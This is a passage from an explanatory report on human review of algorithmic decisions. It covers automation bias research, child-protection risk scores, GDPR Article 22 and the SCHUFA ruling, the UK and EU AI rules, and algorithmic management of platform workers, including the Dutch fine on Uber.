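Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the results are nearly the same for generative AI, even though it can discuss its answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone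 (*g* = −0.35).

The second figure deserves more caution than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, and experiments that include one may differ from the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They also required peer review, which takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models weaker than those on sale in late 2026. Stronger models raise *p*, and the table above suggests that the shortfall will grow unless reviewers improve too.

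Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither analysis can show that explanations caused the gains, because experiments that provide them may differ in other ways. A gain over people working alone could also come from people following the software more closely in general, including when it is wrong.

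If people add little when the software is usually right, an agency could send them only the cases where the software is unsure. This should help, since software that is only 60% accurate is easier to outperform. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Unless a decision is yes-or-no, a person who rejects a wrong suggestion must still find the right answer, and these participants did so in only 28.9% of cases.

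Effort also affects whether people correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. In the invented benefit system described earlier, a caseworker who must type a reason before closing a flagged case faces the same kind of extra work.

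People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and members of the general public could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI. The rates of following wrong advice were 9.0% and 3.9%, respectively. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice, so training that only warned them about automation bias might have made them less accurate. The study's design could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software failed to flag it.

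### Child protection workers

The best evidence for human oversight comes from child protection. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from administrative records on the family. If the score for a child's predicted risk of entering foster care reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

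For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the model, so some families received the wrong score. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues study errors that nobody could ethically have introduced as an experiment. Using 11,802 referrals up to December 2017, they later recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers used their own judgment as well as the scores. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, against around 30% of the others. The outcomes supported their decisions, as more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

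Workers were less good at resisting false alarms. They left uninvestigated 43% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, but also 34% of all cases labelled mandatory. Most of these overrides were probably wrong by the recalculated score. For more than half to be right, about 40% of the labels would have had to be mistaken, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report that most displayed scores were at or near their proper value. The recalculated score is a harsh test of the workers' decisions, however, because it left out what the caller had just said, and a high score does not by itself make an investigation necessary.

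In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparities in the use of the same tool. They redid their calculations after the county supplied a corrected dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool selected 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

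The workers reduced the disparity in the tool's recommendations, but the remaining gap was close to the one that existed before the county had the tool. At that time, workers selected 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The hypothetical tool-only rule also selected more children overall, which may account for part of its wider gap.

In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but in the corrected analysis, which used new data, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also question judging workers by the outcomes that the tool predicts, which they compare to scoring a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

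These studies look back at decisions already made. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, updated February 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers discussed reports on 4,681 children. For roughly half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score predicting removal to foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those cases and were free to ignore it.

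Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046, only just significant by the usual standard). The teams investigated no more families than before, and no more of those with high scores, but they chose different families. Children they decided not to investigate later had fewer worrying hospital visits, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they did visit.

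Grimon and Mills think the score freed the teams from digging through a family's history and let them focus on what had changed. The teams' notes fit this account, with more mentions of custody, siblings and recent events. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases. The score was therefore useful as a summary, even though the teams did not treat it as an instruction.

It is less certain that the teams did better than the software would have done alone. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for any group of families, so Grimon and Mills modelled such a group, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score did slightly better on child harm than the modelled algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is firmer evidence that the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. The trial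 was part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, but Grimon and Mills registered it in advance and used hospital records that the developers never had.

### Why the hotline workers did better

The hotline workers had information that the software lacked. In both places, the model used past records, while the workers knew what the caller had reported that day. Allegheny's workers could also open the underlying records, which were still correct when the model's inputs were wrong. Someone who sees only the score, or only the data behind it, has to predict better than the software without any extra information. The workers' advantage probably explains more of the difference between the child protection studies and the laboratory studies than any feature of the screen.

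Allegheny's workers may catch the software's mistakes partly because of their experience, since they had screened calls for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the score was introduced will also be able to catch its mistakes, and nobody can answer that from data that end in 2017.

Time matters because checking takes effort, and research on pilots and clinicians links time pressure to greater reliance on automation. In Colorado, the benefit was concentrated in the longest quarter of discussions, those lasting 15 minutes or more. This does not show that longer meetings would protect more children, because difficult cases take longer to discuss.

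People need the authority to disagree with the software, but that authority doesn't improve decisions by itself. Allegheny's workers overrode the software even when they needed a supervisor's signature. Kentucky's judges had more authority than anyone in these studies and used it differently for Black and white defendants. An agency that treats overrides as proof of healthy oversight would be reassured by both cases, but it needs to know which overrides were right.

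Learning to catch the software's mistakes takes feedback, which these jobs rarely provide. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime but never learns what a detained one would have done. A hotline worker may hear nothing more about a family that nobody visited. Feedback on the software's errors alone can also backfire, since people who watch an algorithm fail may abandon it even when it is more accurate than they are. They would need to see their own errors as well. The case for feedback rests more on this reasoning than on trials, and the Colorado teams improved without seeing the hospital records that the researchers used to judge them.

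It can also help to make people commit to an answer before they see the software's, which is called *cognitive forcing*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies the idea to language models that use other software, cites research on people showing that deciding first reduces over-reliance, and that explanations reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out. The Department for Work and Pensions goes further by never showing its employee the risk rating.

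### Evidence before use

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which moves scrutiny from individual cases to the decision to adopt a system. He does not want the software to decide alone.

An agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be prohibited, however accurate the software. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by open and rigorous tests. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion. People alone would handle a decision that needs much discretion if the algorithm is poor. In mixed cases, people would still make the decision, and software could assist only where research shows that it improves the result. The agency would test whether it does in the laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners,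 and keep monitoring the system after launch.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification before the agency could use the system. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires the city council to approve surveillance technology after a public discussion, and on the public-comment procedure for American regulations.

Robodebt is a good case for the second stage. The fault was in its rule, and people could have found it without an experiment. Anyone who had worked irregular shifts could have explained why a year's income doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight. But the scheme also shows the weakness of the first stage. The department wrote its own justification, and the draft for Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no legislation was required. An agency's written case is of little use unless someone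 outside the agency can examine the data and legal advice behind it. Even then, the answer may change. Cheng's team were outsiders with access to Allegheny's records, and their accuracy result reversed when the county sent a better file.

Laboratory tests may also mislead. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so a trial on Mechanical Turk could understate a tool's value to professionals. It could also miss ways that professionals misuse a tool, as Kentucky's judges did. No laboratory study could have found the fall in injuries in Colorado, because detecting it took 17 months of real decisions and a link to hospital records. A strict rule requiring evidence before use would have prevented the county from running the trial that found this.

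Green would keep decisions with people until an agency proves that software helps. This is sensible when the alternative is a rushed purchase, but it also has a drawback that he discusses only briefly. In Colorado, children in families without a score went to hospital more often than those in families with one. A randomised trial with a fixed end date, approved in public and evaluated by someone other than the agency or the vendor, would address most of these difficulties while still requiring agencies to prove that software helps before they use it permanently.

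Public approval is the least tested part of Green's proposal. He describes procedures that a government could copy, but he offers no evidence that they have stopped bad systems or improved good ones, and he concedes that robust public participation "remains an open challenge". He criticizes governments for adopting human oversight without evidence that it worked, and public review should be held to the same standard.

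## When does the law count a decision as made by a person?

Green's doubts about human reviewers matter legally because European data protection law gives people special protection against decisions made by software alone. Most of that protection no longer applies once a person has played a real part in the decision. An organisation that has an employee review the software's decisions about applicants may therefore avoid several duties, even if the employee corrects few mistakes. How much the employee has to do is only partly settled.

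### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats this as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court set out three conditions that must all hold before the prohibition applies.

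The first condition is that there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, even a simple if-then program can take a decision, but it has to evaluate something about the person. A door lock that compares a fingerprint with a stored copy does not take a decision, because it only identifies someone.

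The decision must also rest "solely" on automated processing. European regulators' joint guidelines, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s, who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, would probably fail this test.

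Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing a benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect because it changes the person's legal position. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. A film recommendation would normally not be significant enough.

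Article 22(2) lets an organisation automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. A European agency that copied Robodebt could not have relied on legal authorisation, because no statute allowed it to establish debts by averaging. The exceptions for contracts and consent hardly fit a debt to the state.

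When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let the person have a human intervene, put their own point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide these safeguards too, along with measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Under Article 22(4), automated decisions may be based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and again only with safeguards.

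A meaningful human review before the decision therefore takes the case outside Article 22, while a review afterwards is a safeguard within it. The earlier review can leave an applicant worse off if the reviewer rarely corrects the software, because the applicant gains little from the review and loses the right under Article 22 to contest the result.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks and other firms scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, and refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

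The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU because it saw a gap in the law. If the bank alone makes the decision, SCHUFA does not have to disclose the information required for Article 22 decisions. The bank might have to disclose it, but generally does not have it.

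In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On those facts, the score had a "determining role" and significantly affected the applicant. The doubtful step was calling a score a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, nobody disputed that software produced the scores or that Article 22 covers credit refusals. The Court justified calling the score a decision by the broad meaning of the word and by the risk that companies would otherwise get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

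The ruling makes the agency, not just the lender, responsible for complying with Article 22, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. It does not ban credit scoring. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court seriously doubted that it did, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

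The Court relied on the link between a low score and a refusal. It did not examine what a bank employee does with an application, and it gave no percentage at which a score begins to play a determining role.

### A lender that almost always follows the score

Suppose a lender buys scores from an agency and receives 1,000 applications. It refuses 196 of the 200 applicants who score below its cut-off. Of the 800 who score above it, the lender approves 560 and refuses 240, mostly because their income is too low. Its decisions match the scores in 756 cases, or about 76%, which the lender might offer as evidence that its staff use their own judgment. But it refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, and this is the relevant figure because the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned applicants with insufficient scores.

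Even 98% does not prove that the score caused the refusals. People with low scores may also have unpaid bills and irregular incomes, and a careful employee might have refused most of them anyway. The lender could find out by hiding the score from its staff for a random sample of low-scoring applications. If staff still refused 95% of the sample, the score would be making little difference, but if they refused only 45%, it would be changing the outcome in about half of these cases. The CJEU did not discuss evidence of this kind, but it is directly relevant to whether a lender draws strongly on a score.

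The table applies the GDPR guidelines to the lender's refusal and the SCHUFA ruling to the agency's score. The answers in the third row are the least certain.

| How the lender treats low scores | Is the lender's refusal solely automated? | Is the agency's score itself a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A website refuses everyone below the cut-off | Yes | Yes |
| An employee confirms each refusal without reading the file | Yes, because the review is a token gesture | Yes |
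| An employee reads the file and can approve the loan, but refuses 98% | Probably not, if the review is real | Probably, unless staff would have refused the same people without the score |
| An employee weighs the score with other evidence and often approves the loan | No | Probably not |

In the third row, the applicant may have rights against the agency but not against the lender that refused the loan. If the lender had calculated the score itself, there would be no separate agency, so the gap that worried the CJEU would not arise in the same form, and the case would depend much more on what the employee did.

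### What makes a review meaningful

The Dutch Data Protection Authority put draft guidance on what counts as meaningful human intervention out for consultation in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the guidance in four parts, covering people, technology, process and governance.

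The draft's section on people covers what reviewers know and may take into account. In one example, software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look fraudulent. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider such facts. The authority does not assume that more information is always better, since reviewers have their own biases and asking for more details can burden the person concerned.

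On technology, the guidance recommends screens that present data in context and do not encourage automation bias. The draft also covers the order in which reviewers see information and the opposite problem, unjustified distrust of algorithms. It also describes an interviewer who thinks a job candidate lacks leadership qualities, but starts to doubt that judgement because software has given the candidate's cover letter a score of 9 and the interviewer finds it hard to defend an impression against a number.

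The process has to bring in reviewers at the right time, keep their workload manageable, and give them real authority to override the software. Formal authority may not be enough. The draft gives the example of a hypothetical firm that assesses insurance claims and tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. The reviewers could disagree with the software and still be under pressure to reach the same result.

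Governance covers written policies, training, and monitoring, which includes tracking how often reviewers override the software. The lender above overrides 2% of low scores, and whether that is too few depends on how many of the 200 applicants would have repaid.

These four parts fit the evidence on overseers fairly well. The child protection workers who caught a model's errors had information that the model lacked, as the part on people recommends. But such guidance does not bind a court, and the draft describes itself as a tool and "not a checklist". A company could follow most of it and still have reviewers who make the software's decisions worse. The draft also warns that people who focus on the review can miss a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical whoever makes it.

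### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would let a lender rely on the exception for contracts even if an employee could have made the same decision. Under the present wording, a lender cannot easily tell whether automation is "necessary" when it could hire more staff instead, so the change would give companies more certainty. It would also make the exception much wider, since speed and cost are reasons to automate almost any contract decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

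These amendments have not passed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February, after which the two can start negotiating (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until they agree on a text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

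### Britain's new rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This requirement addresses the same problem as the SCHUFA ruling, which British courts may consider but do not have to follow.

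Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, but the general prohibition no longer applies to decisions that use most other data. A British lender can refuse loans automatically without showing that automation is necessary for a contract or obtaining explicit consent, provided it has a lawful basis for using the data and offers the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards require the lender to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant.

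Article 22C has applied since 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026). It has an odd effect on the Universal Credit advances described earlier. If the Department for Work and Pensions approves a low-risk request automatically, the claimant has probably received a solely automated decision and is entitled to the safeguards, but has little reason to use them because they already have the money. If the model flagged the request and an employee refused it, the claimant probably has no rights under Article 22C, because the employee was free to approve it and the review therefore seems meaningful enough. Article 22C does not cover the model's role in selecting that request for review, unless the referral itself counts as a significant decision.

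Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the law as a whole "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and warns that people may be unable to get redress when AI harms them.

### Officials who rely on a recommendation

Huq looks to the common law to cover cases that Article 22C leaves out. Public authorities in Britain must inform themselves before they decide. This is called the Tameside duty, after a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council there abandoned its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives, which left it little time to select pupils for the new school year. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

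The case reached the House of Lords, then the highest court, where the minister lost. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that the same duty applies when AI materially influences an official's decision. The authority should look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it has to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. An official who knows a claimant's risk score but does not know how often such scores are wrong is in much the same position as the minister, who knew of the threat but not what it meant for the council's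 plan. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the source or quality of their inputs.

In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court held that an authority with this duty mainly decides for itself how far to inquire. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information (the *Wednesbury* standard), not just because further inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational.

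Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He argues for a more demanding duty and suggests courts could review decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision, so the authority has to find out more even though the court's test stays the same.

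The difference would matter for an authority that has done only a little checking. Suppose a council ranks housing applicants with a tool that its vendor describes as 90% accurate, and the council never tests the tool on disabled applicants. Under the *Wednesbury* standard, the judge considers whether any reasonable council could have been satisfied with the vendor's figure. Under closer review, the judge could decide whether the testing was adequate given the risk to disabled people. Huq's approach is easier for courts to adopt because it needs no new test, but Craig's would do more for applicants in a case like this. Neither helps someone refused by a private lender, because the *Tameside* duty applies to public decisions.

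### What the EU's AI Act requires

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act imposes its main duties according to what an organisation uses a system for, even when a person takes the final decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs and scores people's credit among the high-risk uses, and the Act also covers systems that authorities use to assess people's entitlement to essential benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it performs a narrow preparatory task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

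Article 14 concerns the provider, the organisation that supplies the system. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must build the necessary measures into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the organisation that uses it. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
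- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

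Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend use if the system may pose a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

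The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because a provider could satisfy much of it with a warning in the manual, and there is little evidence that awareness alone helps people catch mistakes. It also covers only excessive trust in software, although people reject correct advice too, as the US military trainees did. The Dutch guidance deals with both problems and is more specific about workload, which Article 26 covers only through the vague word "support".

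### Should these duties have waited?

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, another part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A bank that uses a credit-scoring system therefore does not yet have to meet the Act's oversight requirements, although it must still comply with the GDPR.

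The main argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. If a provider follows an official European standard, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Without standards, each provider has to work out what effective oversight requires and may have to redesign its product later, which is hardest for small companies. Some countries had also not set up authorities to enforce the rules. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission wanted to deal with such problems and reduce the regulatory burden.

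People assessed by these systems in the meantime have less protection because of the delay. The European Commission considers existing law "insufficient" for the specific problems of AI. If a recruiter uses CV-ranking software but seriously reviews each application, a rejected candidate falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act was supposed to cover this candidate, but its oversight duties will not apply until December 2027.

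Some critics of the delay wanted less regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that a later date leaves those requirements in place.

The new dates may not solve the problem of missing standards either. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to confirmation that the standards were ready. *The Digital Omnibus*, an overview by the law firm NautaDutilh, explains that the final text uses fixed dates instead. This prevents an indefinite delay and lets companies plan, but if the remaining standards are late again, providers will face the same difficulty in December 2027.

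The lack of standards is a better reason to postpone Article 14 than Article 26. A provider may need a technical standard to know how to design and test a system for oversight, but an employer can train its recruiters and give them the authority to reject a ranking without one. The employer does need the provider's account of where the software tends to fail, so it could not have met every duty in August 2026. Legislators could still have kept the original date for the basic staffing duties and postponed only the parts that depend on the provider's work.

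## Who sets the rules when software manages workers?

The AI Act's oversight duties for employers start in December 2027, but software has managed drivers and couriers for more than a decade. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues called this "algorithmic management" in a 2015 study of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. The term covers software that does a manager's work, such as assigning jobs, setting pay, rating performance and disciplining people. Human Rights Watch researchers Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Algorithmic management started in food delivery and ride-hailing, and companies now also use it for cleaning, care work and translation.

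A platform, the company that runs an app that manages workers, sets the general policy as well as the specification, the threshold and the screen, whereas a benefits agency at least starts from a statute.

### Rules the platform writes alone

| Decision | A rule that the platform sets | What the worker usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | How much distance, ratings and past refusals count | A job offer, or no offer |
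| Price | How fares rise with demand, and the platform's share | The pay for one job |
| Rating | Which reviews count, and for how long | A score |
| Discipline | The score or fraud signal that blocks an account | A message that the account is blocked |

Customers rate workers, but the platform decides what effect the ratings have. Wang (2026) explains in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, uses a "Job Success Score" that affects where a person appears in clients' searches. A freelancer who stops getting invitations may have dropped in the ranking, or clients may want something else. The freelancer usually cannot tell which, though the platform can.

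Suppose a delivery app ranks couriers by a weighted average of their customer rating (as a share of the maximum) and the share of offers they accept. Courier A has a rating of 0.98 and accepts 60% of offers. Courier B has a rating of 0.92 and accepts 95%. If the rating has a weight of 0.9 and acceptance a weight of 0.1, A scores 0.942 and B scores 0.923, so A gets the first offer. If the platform changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, A falls to 0.866 and B rises to 0.929. B now gets the first offer, even though neither courier has done anything differently.

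Weights like these are seldom part of the contract, so a platform can change them without asking anyone to accept new terms. The EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters, but it protects businesses that sell to consumers through a platform, and many workers fall outside it.

The change of weights also gives workers more to lose by refusing a job. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a similar rule at the delivery company Deliveroo. Someone had decided that the company's system should reduce riders' access to shifts after they missed work, whatever the reason, even illness or a strike.

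It is hard to tell how common such control is. Wang cites a 2026 survey of 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries, in which 43% faced a combination of surveillance, competitive incentives and little freedom over their work. The survey used a convenience sample, so the percentage cannot be generalized to all platform workers.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It extended the complaint in 2021. The drivers objected to how Uber informed them, to transfers of their data outside the EU, and to automated decisions that disconnected them from the app. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the CNIL passed the complaint to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which started investigating in April 2021, according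 to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Other drivers had sued Uber in Amsterdam with help from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They were members of a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, and a driver in Portugal. Some had lost their accounts after Uber's software flagged them for fraud. Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and the district court accepted this in 2021.

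On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's role in the deactivations was much more than symbolic, and it ordered the company to explain them. In a related judgment it required Uber to explain how its software used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares. A third judgment that day went against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The orders required the companies to provide information but did not restore anyone's account. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied properly and set the penalties it owed at €584,000.

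The regulator's case ended in a much larger sum. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced it on 21 August. The fine covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes which deactivations the Dutch authority found to be fully automated:

- temporary deactivation of drivers suspected of fraud;
- temporary deactivation of drivers with low customer ratings;
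- permanent deactivation of drivers with low customer ratings.

The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. In all three situations, the authority found no human intervention. This case is simpler than the one in the Court of Appeal, where the judges had to consider how much Uber's reviewers had actually done.

The authority also had to show that the decisions significantly affected drivers, one of the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR. It reasoned that a driver with a blocked account cannot accept rides and so earns nothing through Uber. It applied this reasoning to both temporary and permanent deactivations. A driver may have other work, and a suspension may last only a day, but the driver cannot know how long it will last when the app stops working. The authority separately found that Uber had told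 drivers too little about automated decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that the company told Reuters its policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. Uber described suspensions for suspected fraud as usually brief and denied that it had ever automated a permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, instead reported Uber as saying that it *no longer* deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber's internal logs should show whether a person made those decisions before 2023.

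Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year out of five and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. It also weakens any claim that human review would have been impractical, since one employee spending an hour on each case could have reviewed all 126 in less than a month.

The fine reflects the company's size more than the number of drivers. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion. The GDPR allows a fine of up to 4% of turnover, or €1.78 billion here, so the authority imposed about 46% of the maximum.

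The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 based on the same French complaint. Uber is contesting both fines and has appealed against the new one. No court had given a final judgment when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026. The authority considers that Uber has stopped the violations. The drivers receive none of the fine, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

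### The Platform Work Directive

The drivers took six years to get this far using a general privacy law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, contains rules written for their situation. It is best known for presuming that people are employees if the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of its third chapter, on algorithmic management, also applies to the self-employed.

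An employer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a manager play a real part in each decision. The directive's chapter closes this gap by covering systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers. The duties to inform, explain and review therefore apply even if a manager decides and the software only recommends.

Article 7 limits the data that these systems may use. A platform may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. It may not try to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or going on strike. It may not infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, health or political opinions, or identify a worker by searching a database of other people's biometric data. The wording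 appears to allow an app to compare a driver's selfie with that driver's own stored photograph.

Article 8 treats algorithmic management as high-risk data processing, so a platform must assess its effects on data protection. The platform must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the representatives the finished assessment.

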